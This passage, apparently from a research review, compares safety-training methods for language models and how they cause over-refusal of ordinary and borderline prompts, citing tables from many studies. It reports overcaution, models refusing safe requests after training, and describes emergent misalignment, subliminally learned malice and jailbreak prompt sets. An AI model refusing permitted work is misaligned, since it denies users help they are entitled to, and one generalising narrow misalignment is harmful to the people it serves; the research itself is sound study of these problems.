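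A simulation by Chen and colleagues suggests why that could matter. They represented a model's behaviour as two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Training that resembled reinforcement learning moved the second curve to its target and left the first almost unchanged, while training that resembled SFT took probability away from the first. But when the target was further away, the reinforcement learning version also began to forget. When the model had only one curve, the reinforcement learning version forgot slightly more than the SFT version, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old behaviour compared with 0.64 for SFT.

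The simulation is only an analogy because it has no prompts, but in it reinforcement learning did well when old and new behaviour could change separately. The measurements of shared features described earlier suggest that a model can't easily change its responses to harmful prompts without also changing its responses to borderline ones. Ordinary prompts, such as school maths questions, have much less in common with either, so on-policy training would probably protect them better than borderline prompts.

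### Refusals on ordinary and borderline prompts

The earlier comparison by Xue and colleagues fits this prediction. After reinforcement learning, their uncensored Llama 3 model still answered ordinary prompts but refused nearly all of the hardest borderline ones. Their other SFT runs help show how unusual it is for a model to keep answering ordinary prompts after this kind of training. Every run in the table used Alpaca's everyday instructions as safe training data, and each cell gives the percentage of prompts refused before and after training.

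| Model and method | GSM8K | Database programming | OR-Bench, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, uncensored, SFT | 0 → 95.75 | 0.8 → 99.1 | 16.83 → 99.85 |
| Qwen2.5, uncensored, SFT | 0 → 30.4 | 0 → 74.1 | 10.39 → 99.55 |
| Llama 2, SFT with a few words of compliance before each refusal | 0.23 → 51.18 | 0.3 → 10.2 | 4.93 → 99.85 |
| Llama 3, uncensored, reinforcement learning | 0 → 0 | 0.8 → 2.1 | 16.83 → 98.48 |

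The SFT runs varied widely in how much they damaged behaviour on ordinary prompts, but reinforcement learning did less damage than any of them. All four models refused nearly all of the hard borderline prompts, and rates that close to 100% would hide a modest benefit from reinforcement learning. There was a modest benefit on the benign half of JailbreakBench.

On-policy sampling may not be the only thing that protected other behaviour, since the reinforcement learning run also had a KL penalty. The model from that run was also a little less strict, complying with 8.22% of the harmful requests in SorryBench compared with 1.36% after SFT.

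Searching for stock phrases can also miss refusals. SFT teaches a model to use the stock refusals that the search is designed to catch, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning may decline in other words and be counted as having answered. For GSM8K, Xue and colleagues report refusals but not accuracy, so a refusal rate of 0% doesn't show that the model still solved the problems. Their summary averages don't settle this either, because they are inconsistent. The same untrained Llama 3 model, with identical individual scores, has an average of 89.95 in one table and 70.72 in another, but their own definition gives about 45.

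*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison of off-policy and on-policy training on five reasoning models. Both methods drew harmful and benign prompts from the same dataset. The off-policy method was SFT on responses that each model had generated in advance. In the on-policy method, the model generated responses during training, and a frozen copy of it, the teacher, supplied a target for every token. The teacher had extra instructions to refuse harmful requests and help with benign ones.

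Reasoning scores averaged 3.04 points higher with on-policy training, but its effect on borderline prompts was mixed. Refusals of XSTest's safe prompts were low under both methods and averaged 0.6 points higher with on-policy training. Refusals of WildJailbreak's benign prompts, which imitate jailbreaks, averaged 6.4 points lower. The exception was Qwen3-1.7B, which refused 20.8% of these prompts with on-policy training and 7.6% with the other method. Its harmful responses also fell from 13.8% to 3.9% under on-policy training, so it may have learned to refuse more of everything.

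Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *EOPSA*. They compared GRPO with STAR-1, a form of SFT on a small set of curated safety examples. They also tested their own method, EOPSA, which is on-policy and trains only on harmful prompts. The table shows the percentage of XSTest's safe prompts that each model refused, followed by its average success at resisting harmful requests.

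| Model | Before training | STAR-1 (SFT) | GRPO | EOPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.4 / 54.4 | 27.6 / 88.3 | 10.0 / 83.7 | 3.2 / 91.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 / 71.4 | 16.0 / 92.8 | 4.0 / 95.1 | 2.8 / 98.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 0.4 / 45.2 | 34.4 / 92.0 | 6.4 / 85.4 | 14.4 / 96.1 |

For two of the models, GRPO's lower over-refusal could reflect weaker safety training. That doesn't explain the result for Qwen3-4B, which was safer after GRPO than after SFT and refused a quarter as many safe prompts. On OKTest, another set of safe questions with alarming words, the same model refused about 10% after either method. On-policy training can apparently reduce refusals of some borderline prompts, but the benefit depends heavily on the test.

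The EOPSA column is the most relevant to harmful-only training. The method has no reward and no penalty tying the model to its original behaviour. As in Fu and colleagues' method, the teacher is a copy of the model with instructions to refuse. EOPSA trains the model to match the teacher only at the roughly 2% of tokens where the teacher shifts towards caution or refusal, and it limits the length of the training responses. These restrictions don't seem to explain the low over-refusal. Without them, Qwen3-1.7B refused 4.4% of XSTest's safe prompts instead of 3.2%, though it resisted fewer harmful requests.

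The Qwen team's guard-only experiment was also on-policy and used only harmful prompts, but it seems to have caused far more over-refusal on borderline prompts than EOPSA. The two results are hard to compare exactly because the tests and models differ. One plausible reason for the gap is that the guard-only reward gave any refusal the maximum score, even if the model was refusing indiscriminately, while EOPSA's teacher showed the model where in its own reasoning to become cautious.

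## Can a stronger or differently placed penalty protect safe prompts?

Raising the KL coefficient on harmful prompts can limit how far refusal spreads to safe prompts, but mostly by limiting how much refusal the model learns. Computing the penalty on safe prompts avoids this tradeoff and looks like the better fix, but the developer then has to find safe prompts, which training on harmful prompts alone was meant to avoid. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that taught models something other than refusal, so it applies to refusal only by analogy.

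### Raising β on the training prompts

The clearest test of penalty strength comes from research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that never mentions it. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to be malicious and had it write sequences of numbers. They then used SFT to train a fresh copy of the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on those numbers. The copy learned to continue the sequences, but it also began giving misaligned answers to open-ended questions, which it had never done before. The table shows the effect of adding a KL penalty and raising its coefficient.

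| KL coefficient | Misaligned responses | Accuracy on the number task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.55% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 26.29% | 99.2% |
| 1 | 20.06% | 96.4% |
| 1.5 | 13.58% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 9.87% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 3.57% | 87.6% |

The strongest penalty removed most of the misalignment and took 12.3 points off task accuracy. (These coefficients aren't comparable with the β used in GRPO, because here the penalty competes with an SFT loss instead of a reward.)

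Continuing a number sequence has nothing to do with malice, so a model should be able to learn one without the other, and Liu and colleagues showed that it can. Their own method uses the probabilities the model gives to a fixed bank of answers to estimate how far it has moved in the malicious direction, and penalises only movement outside a narrow band. This cut misaligned responses to 6.45% with no loss of accuracy. The lost accuracy in the table therefore comes from using a penalty that discourages every kind of change.

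To apply the same method to refusals, a developer would have to measure how far the policy moves from the reference on safe prompts, because training is supposed to move it on harmful ones.

*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* includes a second sweep, for SFT on mathematics and programming. Across 112 measurements of behaviour in two 3-billion-parameter models, raising β from 0 to 0.5 cut the average drift from 4.68 percentage points to 2.29 and the number of clearly shifted measurements from 32 to 13. A β of 0.05 had almost no effect, with an average drift of 4.26 points and 33 clear shifts. The penalty also reversed improvements as readily as damage, because it measures only distance from the reference.

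*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that RLHF training of OpenAI's InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, lowered scores on several capability benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. Mixing updates on ordinary pretraining text into the PPO run restored those two scores with little loss of reward. Raising the KL coefficient to as much as 100 times its default value did not fully restore them and substantially reduced the reward. This wasn't refusal training, but it showed that data from outside the training task could protect capabilities that a stronger KL penalty on the task did not fully protect.

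The best evidence for a stronger penalty comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers in one of four fields. They computed the KL penalty on those same training examples, as in the harmful-only recipe. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses with and without the penalty, each from a single run.

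| Training data | On general questions | On questions in the training field |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 → 0.4 | 51.6 → 25.7 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 → 2.2 | 22.7 → 8.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 → 1.6 | 51.7 → 35.8 |
| Security advice | 26.3 → 2.0 | 16.8 → 6.6 |

The penalty removed about 90% of the general misalignment, but only 31% to 62% of the behaviour the data taught directly. So a penalty on the training prompts can reduce the spread of a behaviour to other prompts more than it reduces learning of the behaviour itself. If refusal worked the same way, a stronger penalty would substantially protect ordinary prompts, which resemble the general questions here. But a safety team can't accept a model that has learned only half of its refusals. The experiment also has no equivalent of borderline prompts.

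Kaczér and colleagues also tested the penalty on harmless tasks. One was an invented form of algebra with swapped symbols, in which a plus sign might mean division. Plain SFT scored between 30% and 38% on the three versions with swapped symbols, while the model trained with the penalty scored 1% or less. On questions about Faroese texts, the penalty slightly raised the score, from 41.6% to 44.6%. The penalty seems to block learning mainly when the new behaviour contradicts what the model already does. Refusing a request that the reference would have answered is such a contradiction, so it is much more like the swapped-symbol task than the Faroese one.

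### Adding a penalty on safe prompts

The alternative is to give the safe prompts a term of their own. Let H be the set of harmful prompts and S a set of safe ones. The objective becomes

J = average over x in H of [ expected reward of π on x − β_H × KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) ) ] − β_S × average over x in S of KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

Setting β_S to zero gives the harmful-only recipe. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* instead applies the penalty only to safe prompts, which corresponds to setting β_H to zero.

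With two coefficients, the penalty on safe prompts can be strong without limiting refusals on harmful ones. In the earlier example, a β of 1 on harmful prompts limited the optimal policy's refusal rate to 40.5%. A β_S of 1 imposes no such limit because it adds nothing to the objective on harmful prompts. It would still strongly discourage refusals on safe prompts, where constant refusal could add a penalty several times larger than the reward for refusing a harmful prompt.

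If the model can't distinguish harmful prompts from safe ones, a large β_S may lead it to comply with some harmful requests to avoid refusing safe ones. The new term makes the difference between the two kinds of prompt matter in training, but it doesn't teach the model what harm is.

This version also needs less preparation than a full mixture of rewarded harmful and safe prompts. The frozen reference supplies the target behaviour, so the developer needs no example answers or second reward model. The extra computation is small too. A developer who trains only a small set of added weights (an adapter) doesn't need to keep a second model in memory, because switching the adapter off turns the policy back into the reference, as Kaczér and colleagues point out.

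### Why a model prefers the general rule

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) studied why models often learn a general rule when a narrow one would fit the training data equally well. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary, general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights than misalignment in one field, as measured by the norm (overall size) of the update. The general solution is also more stable.

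The earlier toy model of refusal behaves the same way. Adding 10 to the harmful logit takes an update of norm 5.8 if it is spread evenly over all three weights, but norm 10 if it is placed entirely on the intent weight. Without any information about safe prompts, nothing pushes the optimiser towards the larger update.

A KL penalty on prompts from other fields favours the narrow solution over the general one, because the general solution changes the model's responses to all of those prompts and incurs a penalty on each, while the narrow solution leaves them alone. Soligo and colleagues used KL regularisation to suppress the general behaviour, but according to Kaczér and colleagues, a little further training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to generalise again. If refusals behave similarly, a developer would have to keep the penalty on safe prompts throughout any refusal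 training.

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, compared this kind of penalty with other ways of using the same good data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, aiming for a model that gave bad advice about medicine but behaved well everywhere else. To protect its other behaviour, they used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless responses. Mixing these into the training data slightly reduced general alignment. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical behaviour. No method avoided this trade-off entirely, but the two that balanced it best were a KL penalty on the same examples and a method that trains on pairs of good and bad responses.

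Plain mixing did worse than the penalty, which is a little surprising because, as a commenter on the post pointed out, imitating good responses written by the reference model would be close to matching its distribution. But if someone else wrote the responses, imitating them also pulls the model towards new wording and opinions, which may partly explain the gap.

Kaczér and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their tests, mixing in 5% of carefully selected harmless examples suppressed general misalignment about as well as the KL penalty or better, and it left the narrow behaviour intact. But their penalty applied to the narrow training data, so it opposed the behaviour they were trying to teach, whereas the penalty in *Selective Generalization* applied to separate examples. The two studies also chose their harmless data differently, so neither settles whether mixing or a well-placed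 penalty is better in general. Together, they suggest that the choice of prompts matters at least as much as the choice between a penalty and an imitation loss.

### Penalties that protect ordinary prompts

A penalty on safe prompts may need very little data when the new behaviour has a clear cue. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change its response. The model saw one of its own conversations followed by a yes-or-no question about the edit. In one variant, they added a KL penalty towards the original model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, for 1% of training samples.

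On held-out conversations, the divergence from the original model before the yes-or-no question was only 0.03, roughly the effect of compressing the model's weights to 4 bits. The model also kept its ability to reason before answering, which the usual SFT on these short answers damaged. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that its behaviour on ordinary prompts was essentially unchanged. But their task made this fairly easy, because a question about a prompt edit stands out from normal conversation. Harmful intent is harder to detect, since a borderline prompt can share nearly all of its wording with a harmful one.

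A developer also has to choose which responses to compute the divergence on. Samples from the current policy rarely include answers that the model has stopped giving. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) avoids this problem by computing a forward KL on a fixed pool of answers to benign instructions. At each token of a stored answer, the trainer compares the policy's and the reference model's predictions for the next token, even if the policy has become very unlikely to produce that answer.

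The researchers paired this penalty with a training signal quite different from a refusal reward. They started with models that complied with harmful requests and trained them against probes, small classifiers that detect harmfulness in a model's internal activations. The trained models became much safer without refusing often. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The selected models kept at least 95% of the original's average score on MMLU, GSM8K and an instruction-following test. But these scores measure capability, and a habit of reinterpreting alarming words could make answers to borderline prompts worse without lowering the scores.

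Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, turn the recipe around. Staying close to the reference becomes the goal, and refusing harmful prompts becomes a requirement:

- minimise the average KL divergence from a helpful but unsafe reference over safe prompts;
- keep the probability of a refusal above a set level on every harmful prompt;
- keep it below another set level on every safe prompt.

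The last two conditions are pointwise constraints, which means they apply to each prompt separately. Each training prompt has its own multiplier, a weight that grows while the model breaks that prompt's limit. An ordinary penalty gives every prompt the same weight, which is too strong for prompts the model already handles well and too weak for difficult ones. A constraint on the average has a similar weakness, because very good results on easy prompts can offset failures on hard ones.

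Hounie and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, using about 12,000 examples of safety data and 1,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca. The model refused 100% of held-out harmful prompts, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell by 5%. Reaching the same refusal rate with average constraints or with the baseline methods reduced the win rate by 9%. On held-out everyday instructions, the model's divergence was about 0.2, compared with 1.9 for a model trained with a fixed penalty. On another set of harmful prompts, 96% of the first model's responses were judged harmless, compared with 71% for the fixed-penalty model.

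These are good results for ordinary requests. Both the KL term and the limit on needless refusals covered Alpaca instructions, and AlpacaEval contains similar requests, so the win rates don't measure how the model treats borderline prompts. In principle, the method could set an upper limit on the probability of refusal for each borderline prompt.

### A reference with different instructions

The best evidence on borderline prompts comes from OPSA, the on-policy method that Fu and colleagues compared with SFT. OPSA has no separate safety reward, so its only training signal is the KL divergence from its teacher, a frozen copy of the starting model with extra instructions.

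On a harmful prompt, the instruction allows the teacher only to refuse, and forbids it to offer a safer version, discuss the subject academically or comply in part. On a benign prompt, the instruction tells it to help directly and not to refuse or add disclaimers. The model in training sees neither instruction, and the trainer minimises

L = sum over harmful x of D( π_ref(· | refuse, x), π(· | x) ) + sum over benign x of D( π_ref(· | help, x), π(· | x) )

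Here "refuse" and "help" stand for the two instructions, and D is the total divergence over the tokens of the response. The main experiments used an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL.

The table compares each model before and after this training. The first results column gives the average percentage of harmful responses across three safety tests, and the other two give the percentage of safe prompts refused.

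| Model | Harmful responses | XSTest safe prompts refused | WildJailbreak benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 → 15.4 | 3.2 → 5.2 | 0.2 → 7.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 → 3.9 | 0.4 → 2.9 | 0 → 20.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 → 1.9 | 1.1 → 1.1 | 0.5 → 11.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3 → 32.3 | 0.8 → 3.9 | 0.5 → 8.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 54.8 → 8.8 | 0.1 → 0 | 0.5 → 8.1 |

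Refusals of XSTest's safe prompts stayed below 6%, a good result compared with the jumps of 30 points or more after SFT on templated refusals. But every model refused more of the WildJailbreak prompts, even though the benign half of the objective trained the models to match a teacher explicitly instructed not to refuse.

How far refusal spread to benign prompts depended partly on the strength of the refusal instruction. Fu and colleagues generated 30 candidate instructions and measured how often each turned the frozen model's unsafe responses into safe ones. They then trained models with three of them, using 96 harmful prompts and between 96 and 960 benign ones. For Qwen3-1.7B, the three instructions changed 19%, 58% and 66% of responses to harmful prompts. After training, the models refused an average of 0%, 9% and 19% of the WildJailbreak benign prompts, respectively. These averages suggest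 that stronger instructions increased over-refusal, although Fu and colleagues write that there was no corresponding increase. The weakest instruction also gave the lowest over-refusal on the two other models tested.

The choice of divergence involved a similar trade-off. On Qwen3-0.6B, using only forward KL lowered the average rate of harmful responses from 15.4% to 11.8%, but raised average over-refusal from 6.4% to 10.3%. Forward KL should do more to preserve normal answers on safe prompts. But this experiment also applied it to harmful prompts, where it pushed harder towards refusal, which may have outweighed the extra protection. Using forward KL on safe prompts and reverse KL on harmful ones might work better, but the experiment did not test this.

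### What the penalty can't protect

A penalty towards the reference preserves the reference's mistakes. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of XSTest's safe questions. If a developer used that model as the reference and the penalty worked perfectly, the trained model would still refuse 38% of them. The penalty would also apply to any change that made the model answer more of them.

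A different target can avoid this. Hounie and colleagues use a reference that is helpful but unsafe, so it should have few refusals to pass on. OPSA's instruction to help could in principle make the teacher less prone to over-refusal than the starting model, but the models in those experiments refused hardly any safe prompts to begin with, so the experiments don't really test this.

The penalty also protects only behaviour that the chosen prompts represent. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, users proposed an answer and asked whether it was right, and it always was. The model improved at mathematics but also learned to agree with wrong answers on other mathematical questions and, to a lesser extent, on capital cities and medicine. Only examples that corrected users about common divisors protected the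 model's honesty on that topic, while corrections about capital cities did not. Results varied widely between runs, but the researchers also found elsewhere that protection extended mainly to topics close in meaning to the protected examples.

For refusals, this means a model trained with a KL penalty on everyday chat prompts may still sort lists and write emails but stop explaining how to kill a Python process. The earlier toy model likewise refused 88% of borderline prompts even when its behaviour on ordinary prompts was held fixed. To protect borderline prompts, a developer will probably have to include them in the penalty, covering the range of words, topics and framings they share with harmful prompts.

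Safe prompts that resemble harmful ones may also need more examples than ordinary prompts do. Azarbal and colleagues taught a model to name a colour based on a pair of coordinates and a trigger word, then reversed the rule for words describing positive emotions. Accuracy on every other category of words fell to zero. The researchers then mixed in examples from one of these other categories at a time. A handful of trigger words for objects, foods, actions or animals restored much of the lost accuracy and also helped the other categories. Accuracy on words for negative emotions, the category closest in meaning to positive emotions, recovered slowly even when the added examples used negative-emotion words.

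## Which safe prompts help when they are added to training?

The safe prompts that help most are borderline ones that closely match the harmful prompts in the same run. Everyday instructions can preserve behaviour on everyday requests, but they do much less to preserve it on borderline ones. Even with well-matched prompts, models usually refuse more borderline requests than they did before safety training, and they are less safe than they would have been after training on harmful prompts alone.

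### How contrastive training works

A KL penalty on safe prompts only asks the model to stay as it was. Contrastive training rewards it for answering them well. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* trains its TARS models with the same sampling, KL penalty and updates as the harmful-only recipe, but prepares the prompts and scores the responses differently:

1. Label each prompt as harmful or safe.
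2. Choose the share of harmful prompts in the training set, written λ.
3. Score responses to harmful prompts for safety, and responses to safe prompts for how well they complete the task.

With H for the harmful prompts and S for the safe ones, the objective is

J = λ × average over H of [ expected safety reward ] + (1 − λ) × average over S of [ expected task reward ] − β × average over all prompts of KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

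Harmful-only training sets λ, the share of prompts that are harmful, to 1, so a model that refuses everything gets the full reward. If both rewards run from 0 to 1, adding safe prompts can reduce that model's reward by up to 1 − λ, which is half the reward when the mixture is even but only a tenth when 90% of the prompts are harmful. The KL penalty then applies to the safe prompts too, but at the coefficient of 0.001 used for TARS, it is probably too weak to have much effect.

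The harmful share matters most for prompts that the model can't tell apart. Suppose a share q of such a group is harmful. If a good answer counts as 1, refusing earns q on average and answering earns 1 − q. By the same reasoning as for a single prompt, the optimal policy multiplies the reference's odds of refusing by exp((2q − 1)/β). If the reference refuses 20% of the time and β is 0.04, the optimal refusal rate is 2% when q is 0.45 and 75% when q is 0.55. If the model can tell the prompts apart, it can refuse the harmful ones and answer the rest, whatever the harmful share. Real models fall in between, so over-refusal should rise with the harmful share, but less abruptly than in this example.

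### The TARS mixtures

The TARS experiments fit this expectation. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on five mixtures of 2,000 prompts, of which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% were harmful. The harmful prompts came from two public datasets and from automated attacks on the model's own SFT checkpoint. The safe prompts were ordinary instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset and borderline prompts from the easier part of OR-Bench.

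As the share of harmful prompts rose, the model resisted more jailbreaks but refused more of XSTest's safe prompts, and its reasoning became shorter. At every share, reinforcement learning balanced safety and over-refusal better than SFT on the same prompts. Changing the share made little difference to the SFT models, so it is a more useful control in reinforcement learning.

The researchers also trained models without OR-Bench's borderline prompts, leaving UltraFeedback as the only source of safe prompts. Including the OR-Bench prompts reduced refusals on XSTest without reducing safety, even in the mixtures that were 50%, 70% and 90% harmful. This is a fair test because a language model wrote the OR-Bench prompts and people wrote XSTest's, so the trained model must have learned something more general than the training examples. But both sets rely heavily on alarming words and topics, so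 the improvement might not carry over to harmless prompts framed as jailbreaks.

In another experiment, the researchers scored responses to harmful prompts with a general preference model instead of the safety score. The main recipe used the same preference model to score responses to safe prompts. This change gave nearly the same trade-off as adding safe prompts, and doing both was no better than doing either alone. The researchers chose to add safe prompts and keep the two rewards separate because this covered a wider range of trade-offs, including safer models that refuse more.

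The best evidence on ordinary behaviour comes from 500 random non-toxic requests in WildChat. On these, TARS models balanced safety and refusals better than two larger models trained with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal representations of harmful content. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the safe prompts, because the models and training methods also differ.

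### Matched prompts or everyday ones?

Xue and colleagues compared two kinds of safe data while keeping the harmful prompts the same. One was Alpaca, the set of everyday instructions. The other was a set of matched prompts, which were refusal triggers extracted from the harmful training prompts, each paired with a helpful answer.

The table shows the results of reinforcement learning on the uncensored Llama 3 model. The first three rows give the percentage of safe prompts that the model refused, and the last three give the percentage of harmful requests that it didn't refuse.

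| Prompt set | Before training | With Alpaca | With matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala, mostly ordinary | 5 | 6.67 | 4.44 |
| JailbreakBench, benign half | 10 | 67 | 18 |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.83 | 98.48 | 57.09 |
| JailbreakBench, harmful half | 80 | 0 | 5 |
| HEx-PHI, harmful | 84.55 | 0.30 | 9.70 |
| SorryBench, harmful | 85.71 | 8.22 | 25.33 |

The matched prompts removed most of the extra refusals on JailbreakBench and about half of those on OR-Bench. The model still refused more than three times as many of the hard OR-Bench prompts as before training. It also complied with a quarter of SorryBench's harmful requests, so a developer who needs strict refusals might prefer the Alpaca version.

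Xue and colleagues counted refusals by matching stock phrases, so the real loss of safety may be smaller than the table's figures, and the remaining over-refusal may be larger.

In SFT, matching also mattered for ordinary prompts. Xue and colleagues used only 248 matched examples, compared with about 22,000 from Alpaca. Yet the matched examples cut refusals of GSM8K maths problems from 95.75% to 0.99%, and of Koala prompts from 57.22% to 21.11%. Refusals on OR-Bench's hard subset fell from 99.85% to 59.21%, about the same level as with reinforcement learning.

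The toy model helps explain how borderline examples can protect ordinary prompts. Holding behaviour on borderline prompts fixed means that the bias and the topic weight must keep the same sum. The smallest update that adds 10 to the harmful logit under this condition puts all 10 on the intent weight. Refusals of ordinary prompts stay at 1%, even if training includes no ordinary prompts. (The toy model doesn't explain why 22,000 everyday instructions failed to protect maths problems. Perhaps those problems were too unlike the instructions in Alpaca.)

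One experiment suggests that safe prompts on roughly the right subject may not be enough. Xue and colleagues repeated the SFT experiment with looser versions of the triggers as the safe data. When each rewritten prompt could drop one person, object or action, refusals on Koala rose from 21.11% to 54.56%. When it could drop any number of these, refusals rose to 60.34%, slightly worse than with Alpaca. Compliance on SorryBench fell from 7.95% to about 4% with either looser version. The experiment covered only one model and one training method.

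Matched prompts can also correct refusals that the starting model already had, which a KL penalty towards that model can't do. In Xue and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 refused 56% of JailbreakBench's benign prompts before training, 39% after SFT with matched prompts, and 92% after SFT with Alpaca instead. But the correction didn't extend to OR-Bench's hard subset, where the model trained with matched prompts refused 55.34%, up from 4.93% before training.

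### Harmless prompts framed as jailbreaks

A safe prompt can resemble a harmful one in its framing rather than its topic. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested whether such prompts help. They sampled 64 responses to each of 5,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and kept the jailbreaks that succeeded only some of the time. They fine-tuned each model on one of its own safe responses to each jailbreak they kept.

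A second version of the data alternated the same jailbreaks with an equal number of harmless prompts in the same style, each paired with an answer from the model. Both versions had the same harmful examples in the same order, so comparing them tests the effect of adding safe prompts with unusually few confounds. The table gives percentages for runs that used a random half of the eligible jailbreaks.

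| Model and training data | Successful WildJailbreak attacks | Refusals, harmless but jailbreak-like | Refusals, plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before training | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmful only | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, mixed | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | 20.1 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, harmful only | 0.9 | 91.4 | 43.5 |
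| Llama 3.2 3B, mixed | 6.8 | 52.4 | 13.7 |

Adding the jailbreak-like prompts sharply reduced refusals of similar prompts. It also more than halved refusals of plain harmless prompts, even though the added examples didn't resemble them. As in the toy model, learning to answer harder safe prompts seems to have reduced refusals of easier ones.

Adding safe prompts raised attack success by 2 to 6 percentage points across the runs, an increase Gupta and colleagues describe as modest. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this removed a large part of the benefit, since harmful-only training had cut attack success by 8.4 points and mixed training cut it by only 3.6. Attacks from a second dataset, WildGuardMix, succeeded slightly more often against the mixed model (4.4%) than against the untrained one (3.2%).

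Choosing harder jailbreaks had the opposite effect, reducing successful attacks but increasing over-refusal. When Gupta and colleagues used the half of the jailbreaks that had succeeded most often, the mixed 8-billion-parameter model allowed 5.1% of WildJailbreak attacks instead of 7.9%, but refused 49% of the jailbreak-like harmless prompts instead of 30%. The smaller model showed the same pattern. The choice of harmful prompts therefore affects over-refusal even when the safe prompts stay the same.

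Gupta and colleagues argue that plain harmless prompts would help less because they don't resemble the prompts that models wrongly refuse. That is plausible, but they never tested a mixture of jailbreaks and plain prompts. They did train a control model on plain prompts alone, and its refusal rate on the jailbreak-like prompts rose from 22.4% to 32.4%. Plain prompts may therefore do little to prevent these refusals, but the control had no harmful examples in its training data, so it doesn't show how well plain prompts would work in a mixture.

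### Separating prompts before safety training

Lu and colleagues added a stage before safety training to teach the model directly to distinguish borderline prompts from harmful ones, which answering borderline prompts during safety training teaches only indirectly. They used 250 borderline prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful ones, without responses. At a middle layer of the model, the training loss pulled together the representations of prompts of the same kind and pushed apart those of different kinds, with a stronger push for pairs that were hard to distinguish. They froze the later layers during this stage, then ran ordinary SFT on refusals.

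Lu and colleagues also tested whether adding those 250 borderline prompts to the SFT data would make the extra stage unnecessary. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of OR-Bench's borderline prompts that the model answered, and the second is its average safety score on harmful prompts.

| Model | Standard SFT | Borderline prompts added to SFT | Separate contrastive stage |
|---|---|---|---|
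| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72 / 72 | 69 / 77 | 83 / 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 / 95 | 53 / 95 | 71 / 94 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59 / 93 | 59 / 91 | 85 / 91 |

Adding the prompts to SFT helped only one of the three models on this benchmark, while the separate stage helped all of them. This may be partly because the prompts made up little more than 1% of the SFT data. Unlike Xue and colleagues' triggers, they also weren't matched to the harmful prompts.

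The separate stage also had drawbacks. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the two larger models' answers to everyday instructions beat those of their standard SFT versions only about 46% of the time, though the smallest model did slightly better than its standard version. On capability benchmarks, MMLU scores fell by one or two points, and Llama 3's score on the science test OpenBookQA fell from 45% to 39%. A developer would have to weigh these losses against far fewer borderline refusals. Lu and colleagues tested the stage only before SFT, so it isn't clear how much of the separation would remain after a long reinforcement learning run.

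### AlphaAlign's balanced data

Reinforcement learning can also reduce over-refusal with a simple balance of harmful and safe data. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) used 3,000 harmful prompts, half of them disguised, and 3,000 ordinary prompts from the instruction dataset Dolly. It also included all of XSTest, with safe questions labelled safe and unsafe ones labelled harmful.

The model reasons about whether a request is safe before it responds. Training rewards it for refusing a harmful prompt and penalises it for refusing a safe one. On safe prompts, an answer earns a bonus if a separate reward model rates it above the group average. The paper's training objective has no KL penalty, so any protection of ordinary behaviour had to come mainly from the safe prompts, their rewards and on-policy training.

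Because XSTest was in the training data, Zhang and colleagues measured over-refusal with CoCoNot's contrast set, which contains safe questions that resemble ones a model should decline. The table shows the percentage of these questions that each model answered. Direct refusal is a baseline trained with SFT on stock refusals and helpful answers, using more harmful and safe data than AlphaAlign.

| Model | Before training | Direct refusal (SFT) | AlphaAlign |
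|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9 | 86.5 | 91.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.9 | 84.4 | 91.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.3 | 87.3 | 93.1 |

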